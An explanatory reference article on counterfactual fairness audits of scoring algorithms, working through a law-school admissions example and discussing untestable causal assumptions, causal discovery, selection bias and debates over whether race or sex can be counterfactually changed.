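# Expert judgement and untestable causal assumptions in algorithmic fairness audits

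## What a counterfactual fairness audit computes and what it assumes

A fairness audit checks software that scores or sorts people, such as applicants for a loan, a job or a university place. Most audits compare groups, for example by counting how often the software approves men and women, or how often it gets each of them wrong. A counterfactual fairness audit asks whether a particular person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Nobody can observe the same person living as a member of each group, so the auditor has to calculate the answer from a causal model, which is a set of claims about what affects what. Data can support only some of those claims. Somebody has to judge whether the rest are plausible, and also how much unfairness is too much.

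Courts have asked much the same question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), available on FindLaw, a US appeals court ruled against Cathy Carson, a white employee who said the company had dismissed her because of her race. The court wrote that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had remained the same". If race affected a person's schooling, this wording leaves open whether the schooling should stay the same or change along with race. Researchers have defined fairness differently depending on which they choose.

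### Why a gap between groups does not settle it

In 1973 the graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) repeats the usual explanation, that women applied to more competitive departments. Once statisticians adjusted for department, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men, so there is no sign in these figures that the people reading the applications favoured men.

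A comparison of raw hiring rates can also hide bias against a group. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, invented a set of hiring records in which the employer hires 5.95% of people with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of people without one. In these records, 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction, and the employer hires men far more readily. If convictions were assigned at random, the same employer would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of people without one. Gender is a common cause of conviction and hiring, so it hides the employer's strong preference against people with convictions. Statisticians call this distortion confounding.

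*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) divides a gap between groups into a spurious part and a causal part, and divides the causal part into a direct effect and effects that run through other variables. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies this method to Adult, a widely used set of US census records, where women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. The direct effect accounts for about 16 of those points. "Direct" only means that the effect does not run through any of the intermediate variables in the chosen graph, so someone who drew a different graph could get a different number from the same records.

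A different statistical comparison of groups would not remove the problem. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied every criterion that uses only the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the other features, the true outcome and the prediction. These criteria include equal approval rates and equal error rates. The researchers show that two causal structures can generate identical data even though the most accurate predictor discriminates in only one of them, so no such criterion can distinguish the two. This requires some effects to cancel exactly, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors.

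### The causal model

The auditor therefore adds assumptions and usually writes them down as a causal graph. In this diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to the variable it started from.

The rest of this reference uses an invented example. A law school predicts how well applicants will do from their earlier grades, G, and their admission test score, L. The protected attribute, A, is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The graph has three arrows, A → G, A → L and G → L. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses the same graph for a real problem of this kind. G and L are both mediators, variables through which A affects the decision.

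A structural causal model is the graph plus an equation for each variable. Suppose these are

G = 0.5A + e_G

L = 0.4A + 0.6G + e_L

The error terms e_G and e_L represent everything that affects a person's grades and test score apart from the listed causes, such as effort, teaching, health and poor sleep before the exam. In a real audit, the auditor chooses the form of the equations and estimates the numbers in them from data. Those estimates may be wrong if there is unmeasured confounding, meaning that something unrecorded affects two of the variables.

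With a model in hand, the definition is short. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. In symbols, for a person with features x and attribute a, for every other value a′ that A can take and every possible prediction y:

P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

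Ŷ is the prediction and U is the error terms. The subscript A←a′ means that the auditor has set A to a′ and used the equations to recompute the variables that depend on it. Both sides start from the same observed facts, so the comparison is between a person and a counterfactual version of the same person. Kusner and colleagues require this individual comparison because a system that badly mistreats half of a group and unduly favours the other half can have an average effect of zero.

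### One applicant, worked through

The calculation for an applicant with A = 0, G = 0.2 and L = 0.5 has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the errors. From the first equation, e_G = 0.2 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. From the second, e_L = 0.5 − 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.38. These two numbers are what the model keeps fixed about this person.
2. Change A from 0 to 1.
3. Recompute everything downstream. Grades become 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The test score becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.38 = 1.20.

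The auditor can calculate the errors exactly here because each equation adds its error term to the rest. In other models, the auditor gets only a range of likely values for the errors, so the counterfactual is a probability distribution.

Suppose the school scores applicants with G + 2L. The applicant's score is 1.2 in the actual world and 3.1 in the counterfactual world, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair, even though it does not use A as an input. If the auditor had only switched A on the applicant's file and left G and L unchanged, the score would have stayed at 1.2 and the school would have passed.

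Some auditors deliberately work with the file alone. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that neutralises features standing in for the protected attribute and checks whether the hiring score changes. The method has the advantage of needing only the ability to query the software, not a causal model, but it answers the narrower question of whether the software's own use of those stand-ins changed a decision. Someone still has to decide which features are stand-ins.

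Any predictor that uses only the errors passes the full test, because the errors do not change with A. For example, the score e_G + 2e_L gives this applicant 0.96 in both worlds. Written in terms of what the school records, this score equals 2L − 0.2G − 1.3A. An outsider who read that formula would see a penalty of 1.3 for belonging to group 1 and might well call it discrimination. Under the model, however, the penalty exactly removes the advantage that A gave to grades and test score.

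Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. At least in their linear model, an insurer that fits its prices to both colour and race avoids this, because the direct effect of race on the price cancels its effect through colour.

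Fair predictors of this sort lose some accuracy. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades using survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The typical error was 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables, including race and sex, and 0.918 for one built on error terms. Whether that loss of accuracy is large depends on what the school does with the predictions.

An audit of a whole system repeats the calculation for everyone and summarises the results. If the school admits people who score above 2.5, the change from 1.2 to 3.1 turns a rejection into an admission. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) counts such switches using two rates. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people whom the system would have accepted in the counterfactual world, and the negative switch rate is the share of accepted people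 whom it would have rejected.

### Allowing some pathways and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness rules out any influence of A on the decision, through any pathway. Many people find that too strict. In the Berkeley case, it would treat the effect of women's choice of department as unfairness by the university. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, judge that influence "not unfair" and propose a definition that allows it. Under their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair pathways only.

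Suppose the law school thinks it is legitimate to reward earlier grades, however people came by them, but that the test mismeasures one group. It therefore permits every path through G and forbids the direct path from A to L. The auditor now sets A to 1 only in the 0.4A term of the test-score equation. Grades stay at 0.2, so the test score becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.90.

| What the auditor changes | G | L | Score G + 2L |
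|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| A along every path | 0.7 | 1.20 | 3.1 |
| A along A → L only | 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.0 |

Of the total change of 1.9 in the score, 0.8 comes through the forbidden path and 1.1 through grades. With the admission line at 2.5, the applicant is now rejected in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, so the audit records no change in the decision.

The score still fails a strict path-specific test, since 2.0 does not equal 1.2. Chiappa and Gillam propose correcting the variable that the unfair influence has reached while keeping the rest of its information. Here that means replacing L with L − 0.4A, which leaves the applicant at 1.2 whether or not A changes along the forbidden path.

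*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to pass the changed value of A along a chosen set of paths and the original value along all others. If the set contains every path, path-specific fairness can coincide with counterfactual fairness. At the opposite extreme, the set contains only the direct path, and Nabi and Shpitser read the sentence from the Carson opinion as describing this direct effect. On their reading, "everything else" means the person's qualifications as they actually are, so the court's question is closer to a path-specific test than to the full counterfactual one.

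### The choices behind the number

The arithmetic above is trivial once someone has made six choices. Some are factual judgements about how the world works. Others are about what a school, an employer or a society should accept, and causal expertise gives no one special authority to decide those.

1. Which variables go in, and when A starts to act. This is partly factual and partly a matter of values. Which variables matter for grades is a factual question, but Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, and the list comes from law or morals. Timing is mixed as well. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that an auditor can study the effect of gender from college onwards or only from the moment a recruiter reads the file. A late start makes the causal assumptions easier to believe, and it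 puts any earlier discrimination out of view. (Some critics doubt that a model can change race or sex at all, which is a separate dispute.)

2. Which arrows to draw. This is factual, and leaving an arrow out is as much a claim as putting one in. The possibilities multiply absurdly fast: Valério and colleagues give 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs for ten variables. Even the law-school problem has more than one published answer. In one version of their model Kusner and colleagues drew no arrow from grades to test score, while Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues drew one. A single arrow can decide the verdict. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated credit decisions with a built-in penalty against women. With the correct graph, their audit found that gender changed 43% of decisions along the forbidden path. When they deleted the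 arrow from gender to the decision, the figure fell to 1.2%, comfortably under their compliance line of 5%.

3. What form the equations take. This is factual too. The example assumes straight lines and errors that simply add on, so that belonging to group 1 raises everybody's grades by the same 0.5. Kusner and colleagues describe weaker options. An auditor can postulate a hidden trait such as "knowledge" that influences the scores with some randomness, or can use only variables that A does not affect, though in many problems there are hardly any. One equation the auditor can do without is the one for the true outcome. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) deliberately avoids using it.

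4. Whether the errors are independent of A and of each other. This is factual, and it is the assumption that gives auditors the most trouble. Suppose paid tutoring raises both grades and test scores and nobody recorded it. The fitted 0.6 then credits grades with some of the tutoring's work, and the split of 1.9 into 0.8 forbidden and 1.1 permitted is wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues call the absence of such hidden causes the most common untestable assumption in this kind of work. Rahmattalabi and Xiang likewise say that analysts cannot, even in principle, verify it from observational data.

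5. Which pathways to permit. This is a value judgement. Nabi and Shpitser's example is a physical fitness test, which may be a proper hurdle for a construction job and an improper one for an accountant. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise makes the answer depend on ethical standards and context. Facts still matter to it. If Berkeley's departments had driven women away, fewer people would excuse the path through department choice, but finding that out does not by itself settle what to excuse. The choice extends to associations that are not causal at all. Causal definitions of fairness let them pass, whereas researchers on health disparities count them, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes. In practice the same people often handle both kinds of question. Kareem and Çeliktaş had two domain experts propose the arrows into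 the credit decision and also label each arrow admissible or not. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts reached 0.81 on whether an arrow existed and 0.74 on whether it was admissible.

6. How much unfairness to tolerate. This is a value judgement as well. Exact equality is rare in real data, so auditors need a line. Nabi and Shpitser put upper and lower bounds on the forbidden effect and describe them as the discrimination "we are willing to tolerate". In one of Kareem and Çeliktaş's simulations gender affected credit decisions only through debt and credit score, both of which the lender had declared admissible. Their path-specific measure came out at zero. The unrestricted counterfactual measure came out at 0.06, which failed against a line of 0.05 and would have passed against a line of 0.07.

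## Why data cannot confirm the causal model

An auditor who can run the law school's software can learn exactly how it responds to its inputs, for example by entering the same applicant twice with different grades or different values of A and comparing the scores. But querying the software cannot show what the applicant's grades would have been had they belonged to the other group, and the counterfactual score of 3.1 in the worked example depends on those grades. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) distinguishes the equations by where they come from. The decision-maker chooses the equation for the prediction, whereas the equations for grades and test scores are supposed to describe how the world works.

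Experiments on decision-makers have the same limit. Kilbertus discusses a study in which researchers randomised the names on job applications, and typically white-sounding names drew considerably more callbacks than African-American-sounding ones. This is good evidence about recruiters but no evidence about earlier discrimination that may have shaped the rest of the application. For that part of the model, the auditor usually has only records of people as they are, and very different models can fit the same records.

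### Different arrows, same data

A causal graph's predictions about data come mainly from the arrows it leaves out. If X affects Y only through Z, as in X → Z → Y, then among people with the same Z, knowing X does not help to predict Y. The reversed chain, Y → Z → X, makes the same prediction, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that a graph in which Z is a common cause of X and Y does too. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can tell them apart.

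*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives an example with three binary variables. In the forward chain, X is a fair coin, Z copies X with occasional errors, and Y copies Z with occasional errors. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 20%. Forcing X to be 1 then makes Y equal 1 in 74% of cases. In the reversed chain, Z copies Y and X copies Z, so forcing X has no effect on Y, which equals 1 in 50% of cases. Each of the eight combinations of X, Z and Y is as frequent in one chain as in the other when nothing is forced.

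The law-school graph is in a worse position, because it has an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independences at all. Suppose its errors follow normal distributions, with a variance of 1 for e_G and 0.64 for e_L. The following model, in which test scores affect grades, produces exactly the same data (its errors have those two variances the other way round):

L = 0.7A + e_L

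G = 0.08A + 0.6L + e_G

The school permits every path through grades and forbids A's influence on the score through the test alone. The forbidden path accounts for 1.4 of the total change of 1.9 in this model, compared with 0.8 in the original. If the auditor changes A along that path only, the applicant's score rises from 1.2 to 2.6, which is above the admission line of 2.5, instead of to 2.0. The audit now finds that group membership changed the decision.

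In this case, the applicants earned their grades before they sat the test, so their test scores cannot have affected their grades. But the auditor has to know that order from outside the data. For debt and credit score in a lender's records, timing does not settle the causal direction, because each can affect the other.

### Hidden common causes

Time order does not rule out the unrecorded tutoring from the previous section. Suppose grades have no effect on test scores, and the two are related within each group only because tutoring raises both. The equations become G = 0.5A + e_G and L = 0.7A + e_L, where the errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. These equations again produce identical data.

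| Model | Forbidden part | Permitted part | Applicant's score with A changed along the forbidden path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades affect test scores | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 (reject) |
| Test scores affect grades | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 (admit) |
| Tutoring affects both | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 (admit) |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy* describes how to take any set of related variables and build a model that produces the same data, but in which one hidden variable drives all of them and none of them affects any other.

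A hidden cause can also conceal a real effect. In another of that work's examples, half the patients are treated, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without treatment. These data fit a model in which the treatment does nothing. They also fit one in which treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, but the quarter of patients whom it would save never receive it. An auditor could not detect this problem from the records, however long they studied them.

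An experiment could distinguish between some of these models. If a college gave randomly chosen students help that raised their grades and directly affected nothing else, it could check whether their test scores also rose.

The one result all three law-school models share is that the applicant would have scored 3.1 had A been different along every path. They share it because they all assume that the errors are additive and that A is unrelated to them, and neither assumption is safe.

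### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose a fair coin flip, U, determines the decision on each application. Under one rule, the decision equals U for everyone. Under the other, it equals U for people with A = 0 and the opposite of U for people with A = 1.

| Coin | Decision = U, if A = 0 | Decision = U, if A = 1 | Flipping rule, if A = 0 | Flipping rule, if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
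| U = 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Both rules accept half of each group, and they would still do so if somebody could assign A at random to a million people. But nobody's decision depends on A under the first rule, while everybody's does under the second.

If the coin is a random number inside the software, the auditor can rerun the program with the same number and the other value of A to see the difference. The auditor can't do this if U stands for unrecorded luck in somebody's life. Wang and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how a person's two possible outcomes are related, and even a randomised experiment reveals only one outcome per person.

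*On Pearl's Hierarchy* proves that the coin example is typical. For almost every causal model, another model matches it on all data and all experiments but differs from it on some counterfactual. The exceptions have to be very simple, such as a model in which one variable always copies another.

This is also true of the law-school model. We can keep the original equations but subtract e_L instead of adding it for people in group 1. Because normal errors are symmetric, the data and the results of every possible experiment stay the same. Our applicant did 0.38 better on the test than the model predicts for someone with their grades. Under the new equation, they would have done 0.38 worse than predicted in the other group. Their counterfactual test score is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.38 = 0.44 and their total is 1.58, so the school rejects them in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. Under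 the original equation, their counterfactual total was 3.1 and the school admitted them.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, makes the same point with an invented drug trial. Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health outcome of 5. De Lara's formulas give her an outcome of about 6.9 at a dose of 6 if people keep their rank when the dose changes, and about 12.6 if the ranks reverse. The trial supports both answers equally well. De Lara argues that assuming people keep their rank "can be nothing more than choice", and notes that models with additive errors automatically include this assumption.

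Few people believe that the best test-takers in one group would have been the worst in the other, but there are many realistic possibilities between fully preserved and fully reversed ranks. In the other group, a gifted student might have had a different teacher or picked different subjects. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, captures this range with one number, the correlation between a person's outcome in one group and their outcome in the other.

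Silva considers a predictor that scores people by their standing within their own group. Its scores have the same distribution in both groups, so it passes a test that compares the groups. Whether it is also counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's standing in their own group and the standing they would have had in the other, which data cannot determine. The predictor is counterfactually fair if the correlation is 1, but not if it is 0.5, because a person one standard deviation above their own group's average would then, on average, have been only half a standard deviation above the other group's average.

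Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, repeats their original warning that even experiments on every variable cannot, in general, refute a set of structural equations. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting average effects on groups, but *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* notes that any non-trivial claim about fairness to an individual needs these stronger assumptions. The auditor can instead report the range of answers that the data allow.

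### How people get into the dataset

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) challenge the other shared assumption, that A is unrelated to the errors, in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. Almost all the models they found in work on counterfactual fairness assume that the errors are independent and that A shares no cause with any other variable. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which people normally expect only in a randomised trial. For law school, ignorability means that if the male applicants had been born female, they would, as a group, look just like the actual female applicants.

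Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe and give the 1950s as an example. Most men who went to college then would probably not have gone had they been born female, so they would have had no college grades for a model to adjust.

They then formalize the argument by assuming that sex at birth is as good as random in the whole population, so that ignorability holds there. They admit that this is an approximation, and dropping it would only strengthen their case. The auditor has data only on people who applied. Whether someone applies depends on their sex and on things like their grades, and this alone can create a relationship between sex and the errors.

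Suppose, for example, that half of men and half of women have drive, one of the things in e_G. One in ten men applies to law school, whether or not he has drive. Among women, one in ten with drive applies, but only one in twenty without it. Half of the male applicants then have drive, compared with two-thirds of the female applicants. A model that assumes independent errors will count this difference as an effect of being female, so it will understate any harm that discrimination did to the women's grades.

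Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals only if ignorability still holds among the people in the dataset. They list three ways to justify that:

- The data cover the whole population, as in a census.
- Selection does not depend on the relevant variables, as in a random sample.
- The effects of selection happen to cancel exactly.

A file of law-school applicants clearly fails the first two conditions, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to meet the third. Police records have a similar problem. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes officers who stop people of one race more often, and whose records may then seem to justify stopping them more often.

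When a causal model wrongly assumes ignorability, a predictor that passes the audit is guaranteed only to give both groups in the dataset the same distribution of scores, which is an ordinary comparison of groups. Path-specific audits have a similar weakness, because the usual methods for separating one path from another also need independent errors. Fawkes and colleagues would not assume ignorability for race even in the whole population, since the race a child is born into is correlated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood.

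Silva calls this an excellent paper but disputes part of it, arguing that counterfactual fairness never required A to share no causes with other variables and that the early papers used simple graphs only to explain a new idea.

The two sides also disagree about an applicant who has done well despite a severe disability. Fawkes and colleagues fear that the usual kind of model would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva would score people on both their actual grades and the grades they would have had in the other group. If the disability never raises anyone's grades, a disabled applicant would then score at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual grades. This seems a good defence of the definition, but it does not help an auditor who has already fitted a model with independent errors to a file of applicants. Silva agrees that selection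 is an extremely important problem.

Fawkes and colleagues do not show how much a relationship between A and the errors distorts the result of an audit. A weak relationship might barely change it.

### Letting an algorithm draw the graph

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data. They can sometimes succeed because some patterns of independence fit only one graph. Suppose talent and family connections both help people get hired but are otherwise unrelated. Among the people hired, the two will usually be related, since those with little talent tend to have had connections. When three variables are linked in a row, this pattern arises only if both arrows point to the middle variable.

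The PC algorithm (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line whenever the two variables are independent, either outright or among people who are alike in some of the other variables. It then adds arrowheads where it finds patterns like the one above, along with any others that these force, and leaves the remaining lines without a direction. Three other methods are also common:

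- FCI (Fast Causal Inference) works in a similar way but allows for hidden common causes, and its output marks where there may be one.
- GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) gives each candidate graph a score for how well it fits, and adds or removes arrows as long as the score improves.
- ICA-LiNGAM assumes straight-line equations and errors that are not normally distributed. An equation written backwards then gives itself away, because its errors still depend on the supposed cause.

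ICA-LiNGAM could therefore distinguish the first two law-school models if the errors were not normally distributed. But it assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it could not rule out one such as the tutoring.

PC and FCI also rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only because of the graph's structure, never because effects happen to cancel. Wang and colleagues explain that exact cancellation has zero probability if the effect sizes are random, but near-cancellation can be quite common, and a limited sample may not reveal the difference. Fair predictors are designed to cancel effects. The school's fair score, 2L − 0.2G − 1.3A, is unrelated to A even though A is in the formula, so PC would delete the line between them.

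Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tried all four methods on the records of 299 patients with heart failure. For comparison, they drew a graph with the help of one medical expert and the published literature. It linked 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. The algorithms recovered only a minority of those links, even though the researchers ignored the direction of the arrows:

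| Algorithm | Expert's links found (of 27) | Extra links |
|---|---|---|
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |

The researchers then estimated the effect of gender on death using the expert's graph and the FCI graph, but not the other three. With the expert's graph, the direct effect was −6.88% and the indirect effect was −4.48%. With the FCI graph, they were +3.17% and +5.03%.

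Those changes of sign are uncertain because, with the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both estimates were above 39%, so the true effects could easily be zero or have the opposite sign. The change in the variables' roles is more informative. Ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was the only mediator in both graphs. Every other covariate switched from carrying part of gender's effect to being a source of spurious association. An auditor deciding which pathways were acceptable would therefore have had a different list to judge.

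The study does not show whether the expert or the algorithm was right. Nagesh and colleagues relied on a single expert and drew the graph after the data were collected. The graph also contains loops, which the standard methods do not allow. With only 299 patients, an algorithm could easily miss real links. Auditors can account for some of this uncertainty by resampling the data and using many graphs, but their results still depend on the algorithm's assumptions.

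### Checks that can still refute a model

Data can still show that a model is wrong. Suppose an auditor draws no arrow between grades and test scores and assumes independent errors. This model implies that grades and test scores are unrelated within each group, so a correlation within any group would refute it. The auditor could explain the correlation without adding an arrow by assuming a hidden common cause, but would then have to defend that assumption openly.

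Larger graphs imply many independences, and real data will usually violate a few of them. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) propose a way to judge how many violations are too many. They repeatedly shuffle the names of the variables on the graph at random and count the violations each time. At the usual 5% threshold, the graph fails if more than 5% of the shuffled versions have no more violations than the original. They report that graphs from both experts and algorithms often fail to clear this "surprisingly high bar".

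The same shuffling also shows when a graph cannot be tested this way. If too many of the shuffled versions imply the same independences as the original, passing is not evidence that the graph is correct. Our law-school graph is the extreme case, because neither it nor any of its shuffled versions implies any independences, so it could never fail the test.

Fawkes and colleagues provide a check on selection into a dataset. Suppose women are half as likely as men to be included. If ignorability holds for selection, each woman's chance of being included would have doubled had she been male. No chance can exceed 100%, so if any type of woman has more than a 50% chance of being included, no model of the usual kind can be right. The limit is 75.3% for the law-school data and 42.1% for a widely used set of German credit records. The Adult census records exceed their limit. Fawkes and colleagues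 stress that staying under the limit is not good evidence for a model.

New measurements can also show that a model is wrong. If the school started recording tutoring, the auditor could add it to the graph and check whether grades still predicted test scores among students who had the same amount of tutoring.

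## Whether a person's race or sex can be changed in a model

So far, the auditor has changed A from 0 to 1 without saying what that change means. The National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* gives the standard form of the question: what would have happened to a nonwhite person if they had been white? An expert can't judge whether an answer is plausible until somebody says what would be different about that person.

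In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a gay man for his sexual orientation was sex discrimination. The answer depended on what it meant to change his sex while keeping everything else the same. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. More data would not have settled the disagreement, because the majority kept the sex of the people he was attracted to, while the dissenters kept the fact that it was the same as his own.

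### The argument against a separate "sex" variable

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue in five steps that a causal graph misdescribes what sex is. They consider this a worse problem than having to choose what to hold fixed.

1. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism and that changing one leaves the others as they were. Direct effects depend on this. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, an auditor changes an applicant's sex while preventing their choice of department from changing with it.

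2. The graph therefore treats sex as something that exists apart from who applies where. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this "sex-on-its-own", and the only thing they think it could be is a bodily trait.

3. Some things are related without one causing the other. August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because August is part of summer by definition. Believing in the resurrection is likewise part of what it is to be Catholic. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular graph would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and kept all its other effects.

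4. Sex as a social status is also made up of such parts. People think of mathematics as a male subject and more men apply to study it, and facts like these are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. An arrow from sex to choice of department separates sex from part of itself.

5. These parts are also what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps cruel, but attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them worse in many other ways, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. A graph that isolates the trait leaves out the facts that make the difference.

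Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little basis for separating the direct effects of sex from the indirect ones. In the law-school example, if worse schooling is part of what it means to belong to group 0, then no fact determines how much of the 1.9-point change comes from group membership "itself" and how much comes through grades. This objection applies less to the full counterfactual score of 3.1, because the auditor lets grades and test scores change along with A.

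Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate the reply that an audit changes only one applicant, which does not alter what mathematics means to everybody else. They accept that a Catholic can reject the Pope without changing Catholicism, but say that causal graphs are supposed to describe how things work in general. This seems a good objection to treating a graph as a theory of society, but it is weaker against an audit of one decision in the world as it is.

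The argument also depends on what the category includes. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" accounts of race, which include only appearance and ancestry, from "thick" accounts, which also include social facts such as housing and employment. On a thin account, poor schooling can be an ordinary effect of race. Some object that a thick account would let somebody change race by moving to a different neighbourhood. Its defenders answer that a single choice of this kind is usually not enough to change a person's race.

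Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw constitutive diagrams, which show the social facts that make up a category. They do not explain how to calculate a verdict from one.

### What an auditor has to define

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask auditors to define their terms before calculating anything. An auditor assessing the claim that Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina, for example, would have to state what race is, why they chose that view and whom they consulted about it.

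They describe three views of race. If race is a set of inherited biological features, a model can change it, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, they argue that the concept's purpose is to fight injustice, so race cannot be varied separately from that fight. They suggest counterfactual fairness may therefore be compatible only with the biological view.

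This conclusion seems premature, because *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) starts from the same idea of race as a social construct and concludes that when race changes, a person's other features should change too. Counterfactual fairness already works this way, which is why the applicant's grades and test score rose in the worked example. The biological view better fits the crude test that changes only A in the file.

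Kasirzadeh and Smart's other question, which is harder to avoid, is what stays the same when an auditor changes a person's race in a model. The usual answer is everything that race does not affect, but they ask how an auditor would know what that includes. Kusner and colleagues say that if a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, it should be a protected attribute too. The counterfactual Nora would then have a mother of a different race, and perhaps a different family history and first language, so the auditor has to decide how far back the changes should go.

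Two careful auditors who answered all of Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions could still give different answers and reach different verdicts, but other people could at least see why they disagreed.

### Changing the name on an application

Kusner and colleagues think it is "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They point out that experiments with randomised names, like the one in the previous section, change one aspect of race: how other people perceive it. In the best-known experiment, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and a better résumé increased callbacks more when the name was white-sounding.

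This counterfactual is clear because the researchers changed a line of text. Calling the result the effect of race requires further assumptions, and Mossé and colleagues identify two.

The first assumption is that different ways of changing an applicant's apparent race have similar effects. Researchers could replace "Greg" with "Jamal", or Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If the new name reduced the callback rate by 3 percentage points and the new university reduced it by 8, neither number would be *the* effect of race.

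The second assumption is that the experiment compares the right people. Two résumés that differ only in their names might describe a typical white applicant named Greg and a very unusual Black applicant named Jamal. If Black applicants usually had less access to the schools and jobs listed, the experiment would measure how employers treat the few who got in. That could be what an auditor wants to know, but the auditor would have to justify choosing that comparison.

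Researchers also rely on a social understanding of race when they choose the names. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) asks why researchers compare Greg with Jamal rather than Katie with Claire. A gap between Katies and Claires would be strange, but few people would call it discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, researchers who control for them remove part of the effect they set out to measure.

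Giving two people identical records does not solve this problem, because the same record can convey different information depending on the person's race. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black defendant and a white defendant, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the Black defendant's clean record is more surprising and may seem more impressive.

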